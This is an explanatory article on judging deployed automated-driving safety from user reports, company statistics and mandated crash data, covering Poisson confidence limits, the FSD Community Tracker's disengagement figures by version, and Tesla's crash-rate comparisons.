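# User Reports, Company Statistics and Mandated Incident Data as Evidence of Deployed AI Safety

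## What it takes to judge the safety of a deployed system

People judge the safety of AI systems in public use from three main kinds of evidence. Users report what happened to them in complaints, videos, forum posts and logs they keep themselves. Companies publish statistics about their own products. Regulators require companies to report certain accidents or failures. All three sources are incomplete, because users decide whether to report, companies decide which numbers to release, and legal reporting requirements cover only specified firms and events.

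Automated driving in the United States is a good case for comparing user reports, company statistics and mandated incident data. All three exist for the same vehicles, and a crash is easier to define than most harm caused by software. Similar evidence now exists for chatbots and other general-purpose AI models, including screenshots from users, developers' published rates of harmful conversations, and incident reports required by law. The same reasoning applies to these systems, with rates calculated per conversation or per user instead of per mile.

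### Driver assistance and automated driving

A crash record measures different things depending on whether a human was supervising. The industry uses a scale from SAE, an engineering society, that ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, defines two groups on that scale. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls steering and speed, but the human driver must stay fully engaged at all times. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving within set conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name, while Waymo's driverless taxis use an ADS.

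A Level 2 crash rate therefore measures a car and its driver together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. If the software makes a bad mistake and the driver catches it, there is no crash to record. If the software is nearly always right and the driver stops watching, the rare mistake goes uncaught.

### From events to reports

Three quantities determine how many reports a system generates:

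expected reports = true event rate × exposure × reporting probability

The true event rate is how often the event happens per unit of use. Exposure is the amount of use in which it could have happened, such as miles, conversations or users. Reporting probability is the chance that an event, once it has happened, is noticed and enters the data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors to explain why a rising count of AI incidents is hard to interpret. The technology may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

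An invented example shows how far a count can mislead.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True events per million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 40 million |
| True events | 100 | 80 |
| Reporting probability | 90% | 30% |
| Expected reports | 90 | 24 |
| Expected reports per million miles | 0.9 | 0.6 |

System A has half the event rate of System B but almost four times as many reports. Dividing by miles is the usual remedy, but A still looks worse, at 0.9 reports per million miles against 0.6 for B. Recovering the true order also requires knowing the probability that an event is reported for each system. This is the hardest of the three numbers to get, because it requires an estimate of the events that nobody reported.

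NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry, data that cars send automatically to their maker, may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call, because it learns of more of them. The agency also does not require companies to submit mileage or fleet size with their crash reports, so readers can't adjust the crash counts for exposure using the reports alone.

Press coverage is an even weaker guide. Abraham and colleagues compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced largely from news reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series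 by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, someone following the news each month would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

The same comparison shows why exposure matters over time. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the raw incident count stayed flat while the rate per million autonomous miles declined. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the incidents are explained by growth in driving rather than by greater danger. The decline is consistent with that interpretation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

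### Choices that can reverse a comparison

Even with good mileage data, two honest analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same crashes, depending on what they count and what they compare it with.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by differences between the people, trips or events observed and those not observed. Suppose drivers turn on a Level 2 system on clear highways and turn it off in city traffic and heavy rain. The system's miles are then easier than the miles driven without it, so its crash rate would be lower even if it drove no better.

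The comparator is the rate against which a system's rate is judged. Waymo publishes benchmarks for human drivers in the areas where its taxis run, including 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A service with three such crashes per million miles would have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in San Francisco but a higher one than those in Phoenix.

The severity threshold is the least serious event that counts. Among reported Waymo collisions for which the company gives the change in speed, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. Human drivers seldom call the police over a scratch. NHTSA estimates, in figures cited by Waymo, that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Comparing all robotaxi collisions with only police-reported human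 crashes would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

The attribution window is the longest time before a crash that the system can have been switched off and still count as involved. If a driver takes over ten seconds before impact, a 30-second window (used in NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, the General Order) includes the crash, but a five-second window excludes it. A short window can miss crashes in which the system handed over too late, while a long one includes some that the driver caused alone.

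### What a handful of events can show

Serious events are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate precisely however they are defined. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k events is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. Analysts use this distribution to calculate a 95% interval for the rate from the observed count. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance.

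If a system has five crashes in 10 million miles, the best estimate of its crash rate is 0.5 per million miles, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 1.17, a sevenfold range. With 50 crashes in 100 million miles, the estimate is the same and the interval narrows to between 0.37 and 0.66. The relative precision depends on the number of crashes. For counts above about 30, the margin of error as a fraction of the rate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. Estimating a rate to within 20% therefore takes about 96 crashes, and a safer system has to drive more miles to reach that number.

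A record with no events also limits how high the true rate could be, though less than people tend to assume. If the true rate is r, the chance of driving n miles without an event is e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when rn = 2.996, so a clean record over n miles rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n. For example, a million miles without a crash is compatible with a true rate of three crashes per million miles. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives a one-sided limit; the upper end of the two-sided interval described above is about 3.7/n.

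Engineers use the formula in reverse to decide how far to test. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the vehicle-safety standard ISO 21448 sets the required test distance by dividing −ln(α), which is about 3 when α is 5%, by the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behavior. The system must cover that distance without a hazardous event. If one occurs, the testers cannot simply extend the test, because repeated extensions would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system above 5%. If the event is serious enough, they must change the system and start again.

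All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking any claim of "zero events" for how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed and for how long. If each event has probability p of being reported, the reporting relation makes the limit 3/(pn). When every event is reported, 100 million miles with no reports rules out rates above 0.03 events per million miles. At System B's reporting probability of 30%, the same record rules out only rates above 0.1.

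### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

The argument that road testing cannot settle whether autonomous cars save lives goes back to *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), also published as a RAND Corporation report. The paper starts from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

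The easiest case is a car that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to measure a rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
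| To measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Power is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. At 5 billion miles, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting that a fleet was 20% safer. The requirement rises to 215 billion miles for a 5% reduction in deaths.

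These figures assume that the human rate is fixed and known, but it changes over time and is uncertain. The rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, it was 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 for the same months a year earlier. A fleet with a constant rate of 1.15 would have been safer than the national average in 2024 but more dangerous in 2025, with no change in its software. The benchmark is even less certain for less severe events. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included.

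Ten years on, Waymo has nearly reached the smallest of their distances for deaths, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If a fleet had no deaths over that distance, this would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national average. That average is a poor comparison for a city taxi service because it includes freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles. Proving a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, some forty times the distance driven so far. Injuries and airbag deployments are already common enough to measure, so they provide the useful comparisons. It is plausible that a fall in those would carry over to deaths, but mileage on this scale cannot test that assumption.

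The Poisson calculation assumes a constant failure rate and independent events. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. If a company replaces the software every few weeks, miles driven on the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Deaths are also not fully independent, because one crash can kill several people.

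*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, raises another objection. It argues that Kalra and Paddock's question is unrealistic because it considers only how far a car has driven without an accident. Nobody builds such a vehicle without design reviews and precautions that justify some confidence beforehand, so it would be better to ask how much confidence the driving adds. This criticism is fair, and it means that anyone who already has good grounds for trusting the car needs fewer miles of evidence. But the post concedes that confidence after a run of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it. The criticism therefore helps outsiders less, because the manufacturer holds most of the engineering evidence for that earlier confidence.

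### Finding a fault and measuring a rate

Someone who only wants to know whether a fault exists needs very little of this arithmetic. Suppose a driver posts a video of the car steering toward a closed lane, along with the location and software version, and an engineer repeats the drive and gets the same result. That one report establishes the fault, even if the driver was an enthusiast, the trip was unusual, and nobody knows how many miles other owners drove that day. But to say how often the fault causes harm, an investigator needs to know the exposure and roughly how many similar events went unreported.

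Drug regulators have long separated detecting possible side effects from estimating how common they are. Investigators use reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients to spot problems that the trials missed. But as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, official guidance warns companies against using the rate of these reports to decide whether a side effect is common or rare. It tells them to apply the rule of three to the trial data instead, even though the result, 3/n, is an upper limit that may be well above the true frequency. When investigators have to judge whether reported cases exceed what chance would produce, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for unreported ones.

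Rates, by contrast, can fail to reveal a specific fault that rarely comes up. A fleet might average one injury crash per million miles but have cars that fail every time they meet one unusual kind of railroad crossing. If they meet such a crossing once in 50 million miles, the fault adds at most 2% to the injury rate, far too little to distinguish from chance variation. A single passenger's report of the failure could be enough to get the fault fixed.

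## Drivers' own logs of Tesla Full Self-Driving

Tesla has never published how far its customers' cars drive on FSD (Supervised) between driver takeovers. The best public record is the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer project in which drivers log both failures and drives on which nothing went wrong. The tracker therefore records how much driving the failures occurred in, which owners' complaints to NHTSA do not.

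### How the tracker works

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest FSD testers, runs the tracker and developed it with help from a Canadian Tesla driver. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how drivers enter problems on the car's screen as they happen, and how the car stores the entries until it can upload them. All the contributors are volunteers, and those who log the most receive weekly recognition, which turns the work into a friendly competition.

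The FSD Community Tracker sorts takeovers by seriousness. In a critical disengagement, the driver steers, brakes or accelerates for safety, for example to avoid an accident or because the car is running a red light. In a non-critical disengagement, the driver takes over for something like a wrong lane, a clumsy merge or courtesy to another driver. Light inputs, such as a tap on the accelerator, don't count as disengagements. The headline measure is miles per critical disengagement, which Tesla and many journalists call miles per critical intervention.

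By June 2026 the tracker held records from 387 testers. In the summer of 2024, Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, put the tracker's total at 150,000 miles. Tesla's fleet had by then driven 1.6 billion miles on FSD, or about 10,700 miles for each mile in the tracker. A year later, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, the tracker had hundreds of thousands of miles and the fleet had 4.5 billion. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* reports that the fleet total passed 14 billion on August 27, 2026. The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size, because nobody chose these testers to represent Tesla's customers.

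### Elon Musk and the owners' evidence

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly answered requests for data by pointing to owners' experiences. On a 2022 earnings call, an investor asked for figures such as interventions per mile. Musk recommended joining the test program, which then cost $12,000, to "experience it for yourself" (Electrek, *Elon Musk boldly says ‘join Tesla’s $12K FSD’*). On another call in October 2025, he said of version 14 that "you can see the reactions of people online" (AlphaStreet transcript).

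Tesla partly selected the group these reactions come from. In 2022, when about 1,000 cars had early access, Musk rebuked a tester who had complained on Twitter, saying that "publicly criticizing something he had asked for is wrong" (InsideEVs, *Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Tester Complains, Gets Told Off By Elon Musk*). Some of the loudest supporters also have money at stake. In October 2024 Musk predicted that FSD would soon exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions. Fortune (2024) found no evidence for this beyond anecdotes from influencers who profit from supporting Musk. The crowdsourced figure was around 125 miles between critical interventions.

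Musk has also shared the tracker's data, most prominently in January 2025, when he shared a chart of highway driving with the comment "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reports that miles per critical disengagement on highways had risen from 85 on v12.5 to 724 on v13.2. In cities they had risen only from 21 to 40.

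Even the highway gain was smaller than it looked. Tesla had replaced its old highware software late in the v12 series, and the v12 builds after that change averaged 393 highway miles, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk misrepresents data that shows Tesla is still years away*. v13.2 averaged less than twice that. Electrek has argued that Musk's willingness to share the tracker suggests it roughly matches Tesla's internal data. This is weak evidence because the chart he shared was favorable and Tesla has never released the figures that would confirm the match.

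### The record by version

| Version | Date of figure | Miles logged | Miles per critical disengagement | Approximate number of critical disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v12.3.6 | Summer 2024 | 24,000 | 181 | 133 |
| v12.5, first reports | Summer 2024 | 1,591 | 331 | 5 |
| v12.5.1 builds | September 2024 | 14,000 | 174 | 80 |
| v13, first reports | January 2025 | 8,000 | 493 | 16 |
| v13.2.9 | August 2025 | 40,000 | 342 | 117 |
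| v14, first reports | October 2025 | 4,000 | 732 | 6 |

The last column estimates the number of critical disengagements by dividing the miles logged by the miles per critical disengagement. This count matters as much as the headline rate. Tesla fans were already celebrating v12.5 when Electrek reported 331 miles per critical disengagement, based on about five events. Within weeks Electrek reported 174, from a much larger sample. At that later rate, the first 1,591 miles would have produced about nine critical disengagements on average, and five or fewer about one time in ten, so luck is enough to explain the early figure.

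The v13.2.9 figure is much more precise because it is based on 117 events, which give a 95% interval of about 285 to 413 miles. Electrek called the result a regression, noting that earlier v13.2 builds had averaged more than 500 miles over a similar total distance. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so something probably changed. It may have been the software, but different testers or roads could have had the same effect.

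Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported an average of 732 miles per event for v14, based on a little over 4,000 logged miles. That amounts to about six events, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 340 to 2,000 miles.

### The fall from v14.1 to v14.2

In 2026 Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, drew attention to an apparent collapse. The tracker's city figure had been 4,109 miles per critical disengagement on v14.1 and was only 809 on v14.2. Johnson asked why NHTSA allowed this on public roads. By the middle of the year, further reports had changed the v14.2 figure again. These are the results for testers with at least 50 miles:

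| | v13.2 | v14.1 | v14.2 | v14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | 444 | 9,263 | 1,642 | 1,750 |
| Miles per critical disengagement, city | 217 | 4,109 | 696 | 853 |
| Drives with a critical disengagement | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Drives with any disengagement | 19.8% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 35.5% |

Taken together, all the v14 builds averaged about 1,950 miles in June 2026.

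According to an analysis of the records behind the tracker's dashboard, the software had not become worse. The analysis attributed the fall mainly to a handful of unusually clean early drives, followed by a wider range of driving conditions. Only early-access users had v14.1, whereas Tesla released v14.2 to about 1.5 million cars in North America, with a 30-day free trial. The analysis also found that the share of drives without a critical disengagement had barely changed, from 99.8% to 98.9%.

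That last argument is mistaken. The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, which matches the fall in miles. The change looks trivial when it is stated as the share of drives without one, which fell from 99.8% to 98.9%.

There is better evidence that the v14.1 figure was unreliable. In October 2025 the tracker showed 732 miles per critical disengagement for v14, and the only v14 builds then available to customers were v14.1 builds. To reach an average of 9,263 miles with six critical disengagements, testers would have had to log more than 50,000 further miles without another one. Either that happened or the tracker changed which entries it counted. Including testers with fewer than 50 miles also raises the share of v14.1 drives with a critical disengagement from 0.2% to 0.6%, which makes the increase from v14.1 to v14.2 about twofold instead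 of fivefold.

The dashboard's margin of error does not reflect this. Its 95% interval for v14.1 runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, or 1.3% either side. Under the Poisson formula, an interval this narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, far more than the tracker could contain.

### When the testers change

A change in who logs drives can lower the average even if every driver's experience stays the same. Suppose, in an invented example, that group one has a critical disengagement every 2,000 miles and group two every 500. The combined figure depends on each group's share of the miles:

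average miles per critical disengagement = 1 ÷ (group one's share ÷ 2,000 + group two's share ÷ 500)

When group one drives 90% of the miles, the average is about 1,540. If a free trial brings in many drivers like those in group two, and group one's share drops to 30%, the average falls to 645. The dashboard would show apparent performance dropping by more than half, even though the software is identical.

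The average always lies between the two groups' figures, so a change in membership could cause at most a fourfold fall in this example. The reported fall in city miles from v14.1 to v14.2 was at least fivefold. If membership alone caused it, the new testers must have disengaged more than five times as often as the old ones. A lucky start combined with a smaller change in membership is more plausible.

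Comparing the same testers across versions reduces the effect of differences between drivers, because each tester usually has the same car and commute and a similar idea of what counts as dangerous. The analysis of the tracker's records did this for 17 testers with usable data on both v13 and v14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. Seventeen coin tosses would give 12 or more heads about 7% of the time, so the result is only mild evidence that v14 was better.

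It also doesn't measure the disputed fall, which happened within v14. The 17 testers are unrepresentative, because the data were usable only for people with at least one critical disengagement on both versions. That excludes anyone whose critical disengagements stopped with v14 or began with it. A few testers logged one critical disengagement on v14 and then stopped logging, so they will be missing from any later comparison too. Even with complete records, people's routes, the weather and their trust in the car would differ between versions.

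The same analysis found that 76% of v14 tester records contain no critical disengagement, and took this as a sign of how reliable the software had become. But short records usually contain no rare events. If every tester had the average v14 rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, and each had logged 535 miles, 76% would have none. The finding is therefore what one would expect at that average rate if many testers drove only a few hundred miles. All the critical disengagements used to calculate the average come from about a quarter of the records.

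Neither side has shown whether the software's performance changed between v14.1 and v14.2. The v14.1 figure was too unreliable as a baseline to show either that performance declined or that it held steady.

### A takeover is not a crash

A critical disengagement records a driver's judgment that the car was about to do something unsafe. Because the driver took over, no one can find out whether the car would have braked half a second later or hit someone.

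Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving. At the v14 rate, drivers would log about 2,700 critical disengagements over that distance. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how many of those takeovers were necessary, because Tesla's figure leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented. The comparison also combines crashes across Tesla's fleet with disengagements from a few hundred volunteers.

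Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000 miles. This standard is strict if most takeovers are precautionary, but it could also be too lenient because drivers don't take over when they fail to notice a mistake.

Drivers also disagree about what is critical. On v12.3.6, testers disengaged every 28 miles but called only one in six or seven disengagements critical. Electrek points out that drivers sometimes take over out of frustration or discomfort. If testers had labeled one in ten of the other disengagements as critical, the average distance between critical disengagements would have dropped from 181 miles to about 117.

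Drivers' threshold for taking over shifts as they come to trust the car. A new owner may brake whenever the car slows late for a red light, but after a thousand miles the same owner may wait, because the car has always stopped before. The owner then logs fewer interventions even though the software has not improved, and is slower to catch a real failure. Other owners may learn which intersections the car handles badly and switch the system off before reaching them, which also keeps failures out of the logs.

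Features in the car can have a similar effect. The share of drives with any disengagement doubled on v14.3, which the analysis of the tracker's records traced to one build, v14.3.2. Owners criticized that build for braking without cause and for navigation errors, but it also introduced structured logging of the reasons for disengagements, so testers may have recorded more of them. The figures recovered with v14.3.3. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, that update also began showing the miles since the last intervention on the screen, which gives a driver with a long streak a reason to let a small mistake pass. Tesla may have fixed the problems, but part of the recovery could come from the counter.

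### Zero-intervention trips and an independent road test

The most widely shared user reports are of long drives without any takeover. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes David Moss, a lidar equipment salesman from Washington whose Model 3 covered 20,000 miles that way. The public heard about Moss because the run succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if Tesla had picked his car at random and announced the trial in advance. Under those conditions the run would be strong evidence, and the rule of three would put the car's rate below one takeover per 6,700 miles.

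At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, the chance of driving 20,000 miles without one is about 1 in 28,000. If 100,000 owners each drove that far, three or four would manage it by luck. Avoiding every takeover, including the trivial ones, is much harder. About 17% of drives on v14.2 included a disengagement of some kind, so the chance of even 50 drives in a row without one is about 1 in 10,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a record like this. More likely, the driver's roads are easier than most testers', or the driver tolerates more before taking over. Moss was already known for long-distance trips, which usually involve a lot of highway driving.

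Videos from owners, robotaxi riders and Tesla itself have the same weakness. They show that the system can complete a drive, which even its critics accept, but viewers cannot tell how many other drives went unposted.

A planned road test avoids this problem because the testers report everything that happened. In September 2024, AMCI Testing (2024), an automotive research firm, published results from more than 1,000 miles of driving with v12.5.1 and v12.5.3 on city streets, two-lane rural highways, mountain roads and freeways. The firm's professional drivers intervened more than 75 times, about once every 13 miles. In a follow-up test of v12.5.4 in New York City, they intervened about once every 11 miles. According to AMCI Testing's *Latest hardware and software are still suspect with excessive interventions* (2024), they intervene only when the car puts its occupants, the public or other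 motorists at risk.

That threshold is close to the tracker's definition of critical, yet the tracker's figure for the v12.5.1 builds was 174 miles, about thirteen times AMCI's. With 75 events, chance could put AMCI's rate off by about a quarter, so the gap must come from differences in the roads and the drivers. AMCI sought out varied conditions, while owners logged their ordinary trips. AMCI's drivers were also stricter. Their list of serious incidents in New York includes driving at 37 mph in a 25 mph zone and turning right on red, which is illegal there. Many owners would tolerate the speeding and might not know that the turn was illegal.

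AMCI's rate depends on the routes the firm chose, so it is no more the true rate than the tracker's, and both describe software that Tesla has long since replaced. The comparison still shows how much the measured rate can vary for nearly the same software in the same season. AMCI's testers also saw the car handle the same intersection correctly many times and then fail there, which is a reason to distrust videos of successful maneuvers.

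### What the logs can support

The tracker can detect large changes between versions. Miles per critical disengagement rose almost fourfold from v13.2 to v14.2 and v14.3, and more than threefold in cities. Those who blame the free trial assume that newcomers take over more readily than veterans. If so, the trial should have lowered the figures, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, though its exact size is unknown. Differences of 20% or 30%, which owners often debate, could easily result from a few new testers or a change of season.

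Tesla began releasing the next version, v15, to early-access users on November 21, 2026, and says it has improved the critical intervention rate 25-fold. It gave no starting figure (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). Electrek estimates that the claim implies roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Drivers would have to log about 4.8 million miles to measure a rate that low to within 20%.

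A much smaller sample could still show whether v15 is a major improvement. At the v14 rate, 10,000 miles would produce about five critical disengagements, with a 0.6% chance of none. But a clean 10,000 miles would show only that v15 averages fewer than one critical disengagement per 3,300 miles, which can't distinguish a twofold improvement from a 25-fold one. The first testers are also an early-access group again, with a wider release planned for December.

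The logs are more dependable for identifying kinds of failure. The tracker matches disengagements of the same type within 110 meters of each other, which helps show whether a problem at one location persists after an update. Lane errors and navigation are the two largest categories on v14. Electrek reported that drivers posting about the first v14 builds also described cars pulling over unnecessarily, apparently because the software mistook other vehicles' turn signals for emergency lights.

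Railroad crossings are a more dangerous example. Hetzner describes a July 2025 incident in which a passenger in one of Tesla's Austin robotaxis reported that the safety monitor had to stop the car at a crossing as a train approached. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar report from an owner using v14.3.7, who said the car failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. Two such reports, thirteen months apart, give engineers good reason to test every new build at railroad crossings.

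## Tesla's published crash statistics

The FSD Community Tracker depends on a few hundred volunteers and their judgment of what is dangerous. Tesla's own crash statistics avoid both problems, because its cars report crashes automatically and drive billions of miles a year. Their weakness is that Tesla usually compares its crash rate with that of vehicles that differ in age, drivers and the roads they use, as well as in software, and it defines a crash differently for the two groups.

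### The record since 2018

Tesla's first quarterly Vehicle Safety Report, for the third quarter of 2018, gave one crash per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot, an older Level 2 system that drivers use mainly on highways. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure had risen to 6.36 million miles, compared with a stated US average of 702,000. Teslas without Autopilot went 993,000 miles per crash that quarter, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The rise was not steady, as Motor1 had reported 7.63 million miles for an earlier quarter. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* reported that crashes had risen for three quarters in a row, and that Tesla's claim had fallen from ten times safer than unassisted drivers to nine times.

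Tesla published much less about FSD. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reports an early figure of 0.31 crashes per million miles driven with FSD on non-highway roads, against a US average of 1.53. In November 2025, after a co-CEO of Waymo called for more data, Tesla opened a web page about FSD. It revised the page's figures in February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

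| Tesla's figure | Miles per crash with the system on | Stated US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD off highways, Impact Report | 3.2 million | 654,000 | 4.9 |
| Autopilot, third quarter of 2025 | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 9.1 |
| FSD on highways, November 2025 | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| FSD on all roads, November 2025 | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
| FSD on all roads, February 2026 | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 |

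Between November and February the ratio for all roads rose by about 10%. FSD's distance grew by only 4%, and the rest of the rise came from a lower US average. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company, says that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

The most detailed figures come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting the company's request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. It gives crash counts and mileage by road type for January to October 2025. Tesla froze the data for a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

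### What Tesla counts

The FSD page takes its definitions of major and minor collisions from a federal regulation. In a major collision, an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset deploys. In a minor collision, no such restraint deploys, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* points out that the company had never defined these terms before.

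Tesla's crash statistics have improved in two ways. They include crashes regardless of fault, so the company cannot exclude a crash by blaming someone else. They also separate highways from other roads, which the Autopilot reports did not do.

The US average is a much weaker comparison. Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed even though no airbag deployed. The method also counts every vehicle in such a crash, including any that were driven away, whereas Tesla counts one of its own cars only if that car's restraints deployed.

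Federal data do not separate highway crashes from other crashes in a way comparable to Tesla's data, so Tesla estimated the "US average" for highways using its own manually driven cars. It scaled the national average for all roads by how much less often those cars crash on highways. The estimate therefore contains no independent evidence about how often other vehicles crash on highways.

### Adjusting Autopilot for roads and drivers

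In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, transportation researcher Noah Goodall (2023) worked out how much of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from where people used it. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

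Goodall needed two further pieces of information. An MIT study of instrumented cars showed that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the other miles. A national study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars showed that crashes of roughly the right severity were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them. In that study, 28% of driving was on freeways. If the same ratio holds for Autopilot, its rate on a national mix of roads would be:

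adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

For the first quarter of 2021, adjusting to the national road mix raises Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate for the other Teslas rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because their road mix was already close to the national one. Averaged over all the quarters, the adjustment reduces Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than that of the other Teslas.

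Goodall also adjusted for driver age, which raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Tesla owners were concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, with few of the young drivers who crash most. The adjustment affects comparisons with the general public but has little effect on the comparison between Teslas driven with and without Autopilot, because Goodall applied the same owner ages to both.

The adjustment relies on an MIT study that included only 25 Teslas with Autopilot, many of them driven around Boston. The result is also sensitive to the 2.01 ratio, and Autopilot's advantage would disappear if the ratio were 2.3. Tesla's dashboard implies a ratio of about 3.5 for its manually driven cars in 2025, or 3.2 if major through roads count as freeways. These figures cover later cars and measure crashes somewhat differently, so they can't simply replace Goodall's number, but they suggest that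 even the remaining 10% advantage may be too high.

### The revision of January 2023

Tesla originally divided its cars into three groups: those on Autopilot, those using active safety features alone, and those using neither. In January 2023 it revised its past reports to use only two groups, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology." It also removed duplicate records, as well as events in which no restraint had deployed.

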